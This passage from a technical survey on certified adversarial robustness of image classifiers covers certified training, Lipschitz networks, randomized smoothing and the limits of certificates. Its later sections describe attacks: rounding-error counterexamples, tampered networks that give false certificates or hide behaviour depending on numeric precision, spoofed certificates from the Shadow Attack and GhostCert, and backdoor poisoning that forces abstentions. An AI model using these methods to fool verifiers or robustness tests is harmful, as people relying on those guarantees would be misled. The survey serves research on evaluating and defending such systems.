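and SABR computes intervals over a smaller box around an adversarial example. Neither loss is a true upper bound any more, which does no harm, because a separate verifier issues the certificates after training. AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, replaces the PGD term with a lesson from an adversarially trained "teacher". On attacked images, the new network has to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the originals.

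The table gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent, for three standard ℓ∞ tests. TinyImageNet is a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes. The 2024 figures come from *CTBENCH* (2024), which retuned the main methods under equal conditions. The last row describes networks that Kaulen contributed to the competition.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
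|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (AD-CERT's teachers) | 88.7 / about 0 | 73.6 / about 0 | 46.8 / about 0 |
| IBP, tuned in 2024 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| MTL-IBP, tuned in 2024 | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| AD-CERT, 2026 | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
| MTL-IBP, tuned in 2026 | 83.5 / 66.0 | 57.2 / 35.5 | 41.2 / 27.8 |

At radius 8/255, AD-CERT's network is almost 20 percentage points less accurate than its teacher on ordinary inputs. Its accuracy under attack is much closer to the teacher's, at 36.7% compared with 42.0%, and nearly all of that 36.7% is provable.

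Certified accuracy has improved little at radius 8/255, where plain IBP, a method from 2018, is within 0.6 points of the best result in the table. *CTBENCH* had already found that much of the apparent advantage of newer methods came from poor tuning of older ones. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) then searched each method's settings automatically across the whole range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. It concludes that progress has stalled at larger radii, but that MTL-IBP and SABR clearly beat the older methods at smaller ones.

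All these figures are probably somewhat too high. Kaulen and colleagues report that researchers in this field commonly choose settings using the same test images they report results for. When the team repeated its own CIFAR-10 search using images held out from the training set, every method's trade-off curve got worse.

Verification is also becoming a bottleneck. Checking the best SABR networks for radius 2/255 took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Reducing the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 227 hours without changing the networks' ranking. A wider version of Kaulen's competition network reached 85.4% ordinary accuracy at this radius, but α,β-CROWN timed out on 14.3% of images, and certified accuracy was only 60.3%.

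### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

SortNet has the highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its 40.4% is almost five points above anything in the table. SortNet is not a ReLU network, and its design limits how fast its output can change, so no search is necessary.

A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than Kd. So if f(x) is positive, f stays positive within a distance of f(x)/K from x. In the small example, the first weighted sums stretch ℓ2 distances by √2, relu never stretches them, and the final subtraction stretches them by at most √2. Multiplying these gives K = 2. Since f(x) = 1, the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.5, which in this case is the exact distance to the decision boundary.

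With several labels, the certificate depends on the margin M between the two highest scores. Suppose the whole vector of scores has Lipschitz constant K. To change the label, an attacker has to close the margin, and the shortest way is to lower the top score by M/2 and raise the runner-up by M/2. That moves the vector by a distance of M/√2. A change δ to the image moves it by at most K‖δ‖, so the label is constant within

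$$R = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,K}$$

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding formula for other norms. K is the same for every image, so certifying a prediction takes one run of the network and one subtraction.

The formula is useless for an ordinary network because multiplying the constants of its layers gives an enormous K. The product is accurate only if every layer stretches the attacker's change as much as it can, but the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they only rotate or reflect. They preserve all distances, so a product of any number of them has a constant of exactly 1. Training with them used to be slow, and most networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters.

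*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to two billion parameters. An ordinary training step would destroy orthogonality, so LipNeXt instead multiplies each weight matrix by another orthogonal matrix, the exponential of a small antisymmetric matrix A. Because the steps are small, the first few terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + … usually approximate the exponential accurately enough. After each pass through the training data, LipNeXt replaces each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

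The other parts of the network must not increase distances either. Image networks usually combine neighbouring pixels through convolutions, which are weighted sums over small patches. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution of a single channel (with edges that wrap around) preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image, with or without flipping its sign. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with shifts, which move some channels by one position in each of the four directions. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%. The network also uses two other operations that cannot increase distances. It takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels in place of relu, and at the end it summarises each channel by its Euclidean length.

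On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter network certifies 22.4% of images at ℓ2 radius 1, compared with 14.2% for the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison. Its ordinary accuracy is 41.0%. A second network, trained for the smaller radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), reaches 57.0% ordinary and 41.2% certified accuracy. The gain from size is less impressive at this radius, because an earlier network with 86 million parameters and additional generated training images certified 40.7%.

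Wider networks still improve certified accuracy. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Going from 64 to 128 layers made no difference. On CIFAR-10, where a bigger network soon overfits, training with added generated images gave 92.7% ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy of 68.6% at radius 72/255 (0.28) and 55.8% at 108/255 (0.42).

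### Comparison with randomized smoothing

| Method | Usual norm | Guarantee | Work per certificate | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval and linear bounds | ℓ∞ | Certain, but misses many robust predictions | About two runs of the network for intervals, more for linear bounds | Needs certified training to be useful |
| Branch and bound | ℓ∞ | Certain, and complete given enough time | Seconds to more than 1,000 seconds | Mostly a few million parameters |
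| Lipschitz networks | ℓ2 | Certain, but misses some robust predictions | One run | Two billion parameters, special layers only |
| Randomized smoothing | ℓ2 | At most a 1 in 1,000 chance of error | About 100,000 runs | Almost any network |

The Lipschitz approach is by far the fastest. Massena and colleagues applied it to segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image, and certified 1024×1024-pixel street scenes in less than 0.1 seconds each, about 600 times faster than smoothing. But Cullen and colleagues note that Lipschitz certificates are often smaller than those from smoothing. On ImageNet at ℓ2 radius 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 22.4%, well below even the 37.0% of the original noise-trained smoothing network from 2019.

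For ℓ∞, whether deterministic methods or smoothing does better depends on the radius. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, deterministic methods reach 35% or 40%, far above the 7.3% of one-step denoising. At 2/255, the 68.2% that Salman and colleagues reached with smoothing in 2019 still exceeds the 66.0% of the best deterministic network described above.

Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1% rate of false certificates unacceptable where security is critical. For most images, smoothing could lower that rate without the many additional noisy copies they say it would need. In the earlier smoothing example, where one label received 90,300 of 100,000 votes, reducing the permitted error from one in a thousand to one in a million would shrink the radius only from 0.641 to about 0.637. The more serious objection is the amount of computation those 100,000 runs require.

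## What does a certificate prove, and what does it leave out?

Smoothing, bound propagation and Lipschitz networks all lead to the same kind of statement. For a classifier f, an image x, a norm p and a radius r, the certificate proves that

$$\forall x' :\quad \|x' - x\|_p \le r \;\Longrightarrow\; f(x') = f(x)$$

A certificate proves that a classifier assigns every image x′ within distance r of x the same label it assigns to x. The proof applies to one fixed classifier, image, norm and radius, so it doesn't cover other photographs, and a certificate for a smoothed classifier doesn't cover the base network used on its own.

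Most methods certify a smaller radius than the largest one within which the prediction stays the same, so the lack of a certificate does not mean that an adversarial example exists. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) reports that a Lipschitz method certified 46.1% of test images for a CIFAR-10 network at ℓ2 radius 0.141, while attacks changed the label of at least 33.4%. The remaining 20.5% had neither a proof nor a counterexample.

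### A constant label can be wrong

The formula for a certificate does not include the true label. A classifier that answers "truck" for every input satisfies it for every image, norm and radius. One in ten CIFAR-10 test images shows a truck, so this classifier has a certified accuracy of 10% at any radius. One-step denoising with σ = 1.0 has a certified accuracy of only 4.9% at ℓ2 radius 2.0. Cullen and colleagues describe a smoothed version of the constant classifier, in which the votes don't depend on the image and one label always gets 75% of them. The smoothing formula then gives every input a radius of 0.67σ.

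Certified accuracy excludes inputs whose certified label is wrong, because it counts only correct labels. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) also requires the label to be correct in its definition of certified robustness. Correctness can be checked on a test set, which people have already labelled. A deployed system has no true labels for its inputs, so it can establish only that the predicted label is constant within the certified region.

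Murray reports the share of test inputs that are certified, both with and without requiring the label to be correct. The difference is the share that are certified but mislabeled when there is no attack. The table's figures don't account for rounding errors. Its data sets include Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, and HIGGS, a two-class physics data set.

| Data set | Correct | Certified | Certified and correct | Share of certificates with a wrong label |
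|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 95.7% | 95.4% | 0.4% |
| Fashion MNIST | 89.1% | 83.7% | 79.5% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.7% | 46.1% | 36.0% | 22% |
| HIGGS | 71.9% | 82.9% | 62.7% | 24% |

On HIGGS, more inputs receive a certificate than receive the right label, so some certified labels are wrong. A certificate is still a useful hint that a prediction is correct on unaltered test images. On CIFAR-10, 78% of certified predictions are correct, compared with 40% of the others. But this is a statistical pattern, not part of the proof, and attackers can produce images that are misclassified and still certified.

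Suppose a deployed system receives an image z and certifies it with radius r. If an attacker made z by changing an original image x by at most r, then x lies inside the ball around z, so f(x) = f(z) and the attack did not change the label. But the system has only z, so it cannot check how much the attacker changed x.

### Converting between norms

A certificate for one norm also guarantees something for the others, though often very little. Let d be the number of values in the image and M the largest absolute change to any of them, so that ‖δ‖∞ = M. The squared ℓ2 length is the sum of d squares. One of them equals M² and none is larger, so the sum lies between M² and dM². Taking square roots gives

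$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The right-hand inequality implies that an ℓ2 certificate of radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d, as in the conversion for smoothing. It guarantees no larger ℓ∞ radius, because the two sides are equal when every value changes by the same amount. The left-hand inequality implies that an ℓ∞ certificate of radius ε covers every ℓ2 change of length up to ε. It guarantees no larger ℓ2 radius, because an attacker can put the whole change into a single value.

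A colour image of 224×224 pixels has d = 150,528 values, so √d is about 388 and an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.66/255, which is less than one brightness step. A change of one step (1/255) to every value has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.52. An attacker limited to an ℓ2 radius of 1 can change at most 65,025 of the values, or 43%, by one step each. Conversely, an ℓ∞ certificate at the usual radius of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.031.

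The ℓ0 norm counts how many values change. No value can change by more than 1, so a change to k values has an ℓ2 norm of at most √k. An ℓ2 certificate with a radius of 1 therefore covers any change to one value. A colour pixel has three values, so covering any change to one pixel takes a radius of √3, or about 1.73. An ℓ∞ certificate with a radius below 1 does not cover changing even one value from black to white.

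Cullen and colleagues extend the conversion to any pair of norms and warn that an attacker who can choose the norm may find an adversarial example that the certificate doesn't cover. The certificate guarantees robustness only within the converted radius, but the classifier may well be robust beyond it.

### Distance and resemblance

Even a large certified radius in every norm would leave out changes that people barely notice. For example, a 32×32 greyscale image might have columns that alternate between black (0) and white (1). Shifting it one pixel to the right, with the last column wrapping around to the left edge, turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. All 1,024 values change by 1, so the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and an ℓ2 norm of √1024 = 32.

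Most people would call the two sets of stripes the same picture, but they are as far apart in either norm as an all-black image and an all-white one, which is the maximum for images of this size. By comparison, smoothing with σ = 1.0 and 100,000 votes can certify a radius of at most about 3.8.

The distance also depends on the image. The same shift leaves a uniformly grey picture unchanged, so no single radius corresponds to "a shift of one pixel". Cullen and colleagues point out more generally that the ℓp distance of a geometric change may not reflect how hard the change is to make or detect. A certificate for a small norm ball does not apply to shifts and rotations, so experiments are needed to find out whether they fool real classifiers.

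### How rounding can make a certificate false

A certificate remains true despite these gaps. If an attacker shifts the stripes and the label changes, the altered image lies outside the ball that the certificate covers. Rounding errors, however, can make a certificate false by producing a counterexample inside the ball.

The proof concerns a function f of real numbers, but a computer runs a program that approximates f with floating-point numbers. In single precision these hold about seven significant digits, and the computer rounds after each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes out as 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both. Murray points out that rounding can change the network's output and can also make the certifier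 compute a radius that is too large. α,β-CROWN, the top verifier in the 2026 competition, assumes exact arithmetic both in the network and in its own calculations.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned such errors into counterexamples against MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They took 32 certified images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and proceeded in three steps:

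1. Dim the image until the verifier can only just certify it.
2. Use the verifier to find the point in the ball where the correct label's lead is smallest.
3. Make tiny random changes to that point, without leaving the ball, until rounding tips the label over.

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases across five ways of computing the same network in PyTorch, a standard software library. A fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of those successes. CROWN is an incomplete verifier, which means it can fail to certify images that are in fact robust. It certified none of the dimmed MNIST images, so this attack did not work against it.

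Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked unaltered test images. For a linear classifier, an exact formula gives the distance to the decision boundary, so they moved each image that far towards the boundary and tried the neighbouring floating-point numbers. On pairs of MNIST digits, they found counterexamples for up to 23% of images. One change had a length of 333.6087764918924 (on a brightness scale of 0 to 255), just inside the certified radius of 333.6087764918925. The computed lengths also contain rounding errors. When the team required a guaranteed upper bound on the length to lie within the radius, the highest success rate fell to 0.16%, so most of the counterexamples may lie just outside the certified radius.

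The team also reports success rates of up to 21% against randomized smoothing, but rounding is probably not the main cause. The 21% came from a smoothed classifier that used only 100 votes per image, and increasing this to 10,000 votes cut the rate to 4.8%. The attack tried 1,000 altered copies of each image, so a noisy vote had many chances to come out wrong.

The practical danger looks small for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray tested a formally verified Lipschitz certifier that did its own calculations in exact arithmetic. Counterexamples existed, but only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the standard radii, a search among ordinary image files with 256 brightness levels found no counterexample for any certified test image.

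### Classifiers built to exploit rounding

The danger is greater when the attacker supplies the classifier. Voráček and Hein illustrate this for smoothing with a classifier that takes a single pixel value x. It computes (x − a) + a, with a = 210/255, and outputs label 1 if the result equals x and label 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the label would always be 1. In floating-point arithmetic, practically all noisy copies of a get label 1, but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 do. With σ = 0.5, the standard procedure certifies label 1 at a with a radius of at least 1.26. This certificate is wrong, because x = 0 is only 0.82 away and most of its noisy copies get label 0.

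Rounding undermines the proof behind randomized smoothing, so an adversarial example can lie well inside the certified ball. The proof relies on the noisy copies of neighbouring images overlapping, so that votes at one image are informative about the other. In floating-point arithmetic, however, the last digits of a noisy value carry traces of the original value, and these traces add up across the thousands of values in an image. Voráček and Hein estimate that for a typical CIFAR-10 image there is another, differing by at most 2/255 in any value, that could produce only about 2 in 10 million of the first image's noisy copies. They used this to build a two-class CIFAR-10 classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, although each of those images has an adversarial example within distance 1. A company that knew the test images could use such a trick to pass an official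 robustness test.

Murray's simpler tampering added a million to every output of an MNIST network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the final layer. In exact arithmetic, the two steps almost cancel and leave the Lipschitz constants unchanged. In single precision, adding such a large number to small ones causes large rounding errors. The network was still 98.3% accurate, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, but 24 of those certificates were provably false. Similar tampering with a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

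Szász and colleagues built networks whose hidden behaviour depends on the computer that runs them. One was 98.11% accurate in double precision and 0.11% accurate in single precision. Another's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same graphics card when it processed ten images at a time instead of one, because the larger batch changed the order of the additions. All eight verifiers they tested missed the network that depended on precision.

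### Repairs

Subtracting a small amount from every certified radius doesn't reliably fix rounding errors, because they have no fixed size. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier that still had adversarial examples within the certified radius after they subtracted 0.1 from it. They recommend doing the certifier's calculation with ranges instead of single numbers, as in interval bound propagation, but always rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. The certifier then reports the lower end of the radius's final range. This reduced their attack's success rate on random linear classifiers from about 50% to zero.

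Voráček and Hein repair smoothing for images by rounding each noisy value to a whole brightness step before the network receives it, which removes the telltale last digits. They also avoid adding floating-point noise by drawing random integers and converting them directly into rounded noise, using thresholds computed to high precision. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Certification time rose from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds per image when all images shared the same noise samples, and to 31.7 seconds when each image had its own.

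For Lipschitz certificates, Murray adds a term to the condition that the margin has to meet. If m is the top label's lead over another label and L is the Lipschitz constant of that lead, the repaired method requires

$$m > L\,r + E$$

where E bounds the rounding errors at x and everywhere else in the ball. The method refused every certificate that Murray had shown to be false. In single precision, it lowered the certified share of MNIST images only from 95.7% to 95.5%, but that of CIFAR-10 images from 46.1% to 18.9%. Measuring the actual errors on each image with a double-precision copy of the network brought the CIFAR-10 figure back up to 33.0%. Running the deployed network itself in double precision would avoid the loss altogether.

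These bounds hold only if the deployed program rounds as the analysis assumes. Szász and colleagues expect a verifier will need to know the precision, the rounding rules and the exact order of operations, but on many graphics cards that order varies from run to run. Jia and Rinard suggest changing the network instead, so that its weights and intermediate results can take only widely spaced values. Rounding to the nearest permitted value then removes small errors, and the program computes exactly what the verifier analysed.

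## Can an attacker obtain a certificate for a wrong label?

An attacker can obtain a certificate for a wrong label without exploiting any rounding error. The attacker alters the image so that it lies deep inside a region where the classifier consistently gives the same wrong answer. The classifier then issues a spoofed certificate, which is mathematically valid but applies to the wrong label. The change has to be larger than in an ordinary attack, but it can still be hard to see.

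### How far the image has to move

An ordinary attack stops soon after the label changes. Images with the correct label are then still close by, so the attacked image gets a very small certificate or none. A large spoofed certificate takes more distance. Suppose the original image x has a certificate of radius r, the attacked image x′ has one of radius r′ in the same norm, and their labels differ. Then

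$$\|x' - x\| \;\ge\; r + r'$$

If the distance were any smaller, the two balls would overlap, and an image in the overlap would have two labels at once. (With randomized smoothing, the inequality can fail only if one of the two certificates is false.)

*Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from ImageNet. The original photograph has a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.40, and the attacked copy has a spoofed radius of 1.23, so the two images must be at least 1.63 apart. They are actually 4 apart, which leaves a stretch of at least 2.37 on the straight line between them that neither certificate covers.

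A change of length 4 is ten times the original's certified radius, but it may be hard to notice. Spread evenly over a 224×224 colour photograph, it moves each colour value by about 2.6 of the 255 brightness steps.

### The Shadow Attack

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, introduced the first attack of this kind. PGD keeps a change inconspicuous by limiting its norm. Their Shadow Attack drops the limit and instead penalises the features that would make a change conspicuous. For a wrong label c, it looks for the change δ that minimises

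$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta,\, x+\delta+\eta_i,\, c) \;+\; \lambda_{c}\,C(\delta) \;+\; \lambda_{tv}\,TV(\delta) \;+\; \lambda_{s}\,D(\delta)$$

The first term is the average loss over n noisy copies of the attacked image, 400 in the main experiments. It is small when the network confidently gives label c to nearly all of them, which is exactly the condition for a large smoothing certificate. The λs set the weight of three penalties:

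- TV, or total variation, measures how much the change differs between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises rough patterns.
- C measures the average change in each colour channel. Without it, the attack could tint the whole image for free, because a uniform tint has no roughness.
- D measures how much the changes to red, green and blue differ. Keeping them similar makes a pixel lighter or darker without altering its colour.

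Smooth lightening and darkening remains cheap under these penalties, even when it is large in ℓp norm. The attack repeats the search for each wrong label and keeps the best result. (Attacks that shift an image's colours also make large changes, but they aim only at the label and ignore the certificate.)

For every test image on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain, the attack found an adversarial example. A restricted version, which applies one greyscale pattern to all three colour channels, succeeded 98.5% of the time. The table compares the average certified radius of natural images with that of attacked ones:

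| Data set | σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues' summary that spoofed radii are larger on average than natural ones is true for CIFAR-10 but only partly true for ImageNet. On ImageNet, the spoofed radii are barely larger at the lowest noise level and about 38% smaller at σ = 0.5 and 1.0. One likely reason is that the team tried only ten of the 999 wrong labels on ImageNet to save computation, so a more thorough search might find larger radii.

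Adversarial training did not remove the problem. Salman and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on attacks against its smoothed version. The average certified radius was 0.60 for natural images and 0.65 for attacked images.

The Shadow Attack also works against deterministic certificates. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, which either certify a prediction at a fixed ℓ∞ radius or do not. The loss for this attack comes from the certifier's own bounds, so the search favours images for which the wrong label's score provably stays on top. The table gives averages over each group of networks:

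| ℓ∞ radius | Networks | Natural images certified with the right label | Attacked images certified with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 9 small | 42.5% | 46.1% |
| 2/255 | 8 large | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| 8/255 | 9 small | 27.9% | 33.1% |
| 8/255 | 8 large | 28.8% | 32.7% |

In each group, wrong labels on attacked images got certificates more often than right labels on natural images. (The paper's text gives a success rate of roughly 15% at 2/255, which does not match its table.) The rates may overstate what the attack achieved because they count every certified wrong label, including any on images the network would have mislabelled anyway. These CIFAR-10 networks make many mistakes on unaltered images.

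### GhostCert

The Shadow Attack makes large changes to images. In the example with the original radius of 0.40, it distorts the photograph by 13.28 and achieves a spoofed radius of 1.14. GhostCert, the attack by Vo and colleagues, achieves a larger spoofed radius with less than a third of the distortion.

GhostCert again limits the norm of the change to the image, and it concentrates that change where it has the most effect. A segmentation model first divides the image into regions that follow the outlines of objects. A second tool estimates how much each pixel influences the classifier's prediction, and the attack selects the five regions that overlap best with the influential pixels. It then runs a version of PGD on noisy copies of the image, changing only those regions. Like the Shadow Attack, it assumes that the attacker knows the network's parameters and the noise level.

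Vo and colleagues tested three defences on ImageNet: an ordinary smoothed network, a smoothed ensemble of three networks, and DensePure, the method based on repeated denoising. For each network and noise level, they took 100 images that the defence had classified correctly and certified, and attacked them with ℓ2 budgets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10.

In the untargeted setting, GhostCert succeeded on almost 100% of images against the ensemble at σ = 0.25, while the Shadow Attack levelled off at about 40%. Against DensePure at the same noise level, GhostCert's success ranged from 30% to 100% depending on the budget, compared with 30% to 65% for the Shadow Attack. Some of these successes may not be spoofed certificates, because the paper's appendix defines an untargeted attack as successful whenever the defence fails to certify the original label, which can include abstentions.

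The targeted results are better evidence, because there the defence has to certify the particular wrong label that the attacker chose. Against the ensemble at σ = 0.25, GhostCert did this for more than 80% of images, and the Shadow Attack for just over 20%. More noise made it much harder. In a smaller test on 20 images at σ = 0.5, these were GhostCert's success rates against the ensemble:

| Attack | Budget 2 | Budget 10 |
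|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 35% | 90% |
| Targeted | 0% | 30% |

In the same test, the choice of region mattered mainly for targeted attacks. With a budget of 10, a version that changed a random half of the pixels matched GhostCert's untargeted success rate of 90%, but its targeted rate was 5%, compared with GhostCert's 30%. The test used 20 images, so these targeted rates represent one success and six, and the size of GhostCert's advantage is uncertain.

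At σ = 1.0, even a budget of 10 rarely produced a targeted certificate against the single network. The minimum distance does not explain this. Vo and colleagues used 1,000 votes per image, which limits the radius at σ = 1.0 to 2.46, so the centres of two certified balls never need to be more than 4.93 apart. In this case the classifier resisted targeted changes well beyond the distance its certificates guarantee.

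In a user study by Vo and colleagues, participants tended to find GhostCert's images more natural than the Shadow Attack's. Shown pairs of attacked images, one from each method, they chose GhostCert's as the more natural 74% of the time at a budget of 2, 69% at 4, and between 58% and 62% at the larger budgets; 50% would mean no preference. The results for budgets 2 and 10 came from nearly 50 valid participants. Vo and colleagues call their changes imperceptible, but the study did not test this, because participants never compared the attacked images with the unaltered photographs.

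### Forcing the classifier to abstain

An attack that fails to win a certificate for the wrong label may still push the vote close to a tie, and the classifier then abstains. The table gives the percentage of images on which GhostCert's targeted attack had this effect against the single smoothed network:

| ℓ2 budget | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 84 | 8 |
| 4 | 20 | 68 | 12 |
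| 6 | 16 | 52 | 21 |
| 8 | 4 | 38 | 34 |
| 10 | 2 | 45 | 45 |

Vo and colleagues explain that an insufficient budget leaves the image near a decision boundary. This explanation fits the outer columns fairly well. At low noise, larger budgets carry most images past the boundary, and at high noise the images are only beginning to reach it. The explanation doesn't account for why the smallest budget causes 84% abstentions at σ = 0.5 but only 8% at the noise levels on either side.

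On unaltered images abstention is much rarer. Cohen and colleagues measured rates of 12% with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000 on ImageNet at σ = 0.25. They also suggested a remedy for attacks that force abstentions from inside the certified radius, which is to certify that the top label keeps a clear lead. For a label that must keep at least a share q of the votes, the radius becomes

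$$R_q = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(q)\right)$$

In the earlier example with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the label keeps at least a bare majority within a radius of 0.64. Within 0.51 it keeps at least 60%, enough that a sample of 1,000 votes would almost never lead to an abstention. Neither guarantee holds beyond its radius. At σ = 0.5, no certificate from 1,000 votes extends beyond 1.23, so an attacker who uses the full budget of 2 is outside any such certificate.

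The damage depends on what happens after the classifier abstains. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, analyse systems that pass such inputs to a fallback, which may be a simpler program, a slower certifier or a person. If a fraction a of inputs needs the fallback, the average cost per input is

$$c_{\mathrm{model}} + a\,c_{\mathrm{fallback}}$$

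By one estimate, a person takes about a thousand times as long as a network to classify an input. If an attacker made abstentions common, an app store that sends uncertified programs to human reviewers could therefore face a large backlog, and a self-driving car might keep handing control back to its driver.

Their own attack works during training, so it needs different access from GhostCert. The attacker plants a hidden trigger that makes certification fail whenever it appears, such as a small white square in the corner of an image. Adding 1% poisoned training data lowered the share of certified predictions on images with the trigger by up to 95 percentage points, while accuracy and the share of certified predictions on other images stayed about the same.

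### Using certificates to find smaller attacks

The Shadow Attack and GhostCert try to obtain a large certificate. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents the Certification Aware Attack, which uses certificates to guide its search for the smallest change that will fool the classifier.

Suppose the original image has a certified radius of 0.6. The attacker knows that no change within 0.6 will alter the label, so the first step can go just beyond that distance. If the label is still correct there, the new point has its own certified radius, and the attacker steps just beyond that too. At each step, the attacker uses the gradient to find the direction that most reduces the top label's lead.

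Suppose the label changes at a distance of 1.4 from the original image, and the wrong label there has a certified radius of 0.3. Every image within 0.3 of that point has the same wrong label, so the attacker can move almost 0.3 straight back towards the original, to a distance of about 1.1, and be certain that the attack still works. The attacker can repeat this to shrink the change further, using the wrong label's certificate at each new point to guarantee the next step.

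The table compares this attack with PGD against smoothed classifiers at σ = 0.5. The sizes are median ℓ2 lengths of the successful changes:

| Data set | Certification Aware Attack: success | Size | Seconds | PGD: success | Size | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 2.02 | 0.34 | 91% | 2.17 | 2.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 0.83 | 0.53 | 92% | 0.92 | 2.17 |
| ImageNet | 63% | 1.14 | 4.49 | 82% | 2.05 | 51.46 |

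On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the success rates are almost equal and the changes are 7% and 10% smaller than PGD's. The reduction on ImageNet looks much larger, but PGD succeeded on many more images there, which would have raised its median if the additional images were harder to attack. The attack is also four to eleven times as fast as PGD, which is a clearer advantage.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that operators should keep certified radii secret. Operators should also withhold the vote shares, because anyone who knows σ can calculate the radius from them. This advice can help only against an outsider, because white-box attackers can run the certifier themselves. The experiments also gave the attacker access to gradients, which an outsider would have to estimate or obtain from a substitute model.

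### Which uses of certificates the attacks undermine

None of these attacks contradicts a theorem, as the papers acknowledge. In the GhostCert example, both certificates are true because each photograph lies far outside the other's certified ball.

The effect of spoofing depends on how people use the certificates. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018), which introduced randomized smoothing as a certified defence, proposed two uses. One is to calculate a lower bound on a classifier's accuracy under attack, using a labelled test set. Spoofing doesn't affect this bound, because the calculation uses only certificates for the original images. The Shadow Attack therefore doesn't change what any certified accuracy figure for a norm ball means.

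The other use is to certify each prediction in a running system, act only on those that pass, and let a person handle the rest. This protects a correctly classified image against changes up to the radius the system requires, but the system cannot check how much an image has been changed. Lorenz and colleagues overstate the guarantee when they write that, after certification, "the system can be sure that the input was not manipulated", because the certificate rules out only small manipulations that changed the label.

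Requiring a larger certified radius does not reliably filter out attacked images. On CIFAR-10, the Shadow Attack's images had larger radii on average than natural ones, so a stricter threshold could reject more natural images than attacked ones. GhostCert's attacked photograph had a spoofed radius of 1.23, the largest that 1,000 votes can certify at σ = 0.5, so any threshold that rejected it at that setting would reject every other image too. More votes would raise this maximum and might separate some natural images from attacked ones, but an attacker could also optimise for the higher maximum.

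A certificate can help tell clean inputs from attacked ones when the attacker ignores the certifier. When Ghiasi and colleagues optimised only for a wrong label on the CROWN-IBP networks, the attacked images got certificates less often, so checking for a certificate would have caught more of them. Cullen and colleagues argue in their position paper that a certificate gives no information for telling the two apart, which is too strong for these attackers but close to the truth for attackers who plan for the certifier. The ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated in 2017 had the same weakness, since they also worked much better against attacks designed without knowledge of them.

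## Do rotations, warps and colour changes defeat robust classifiers?

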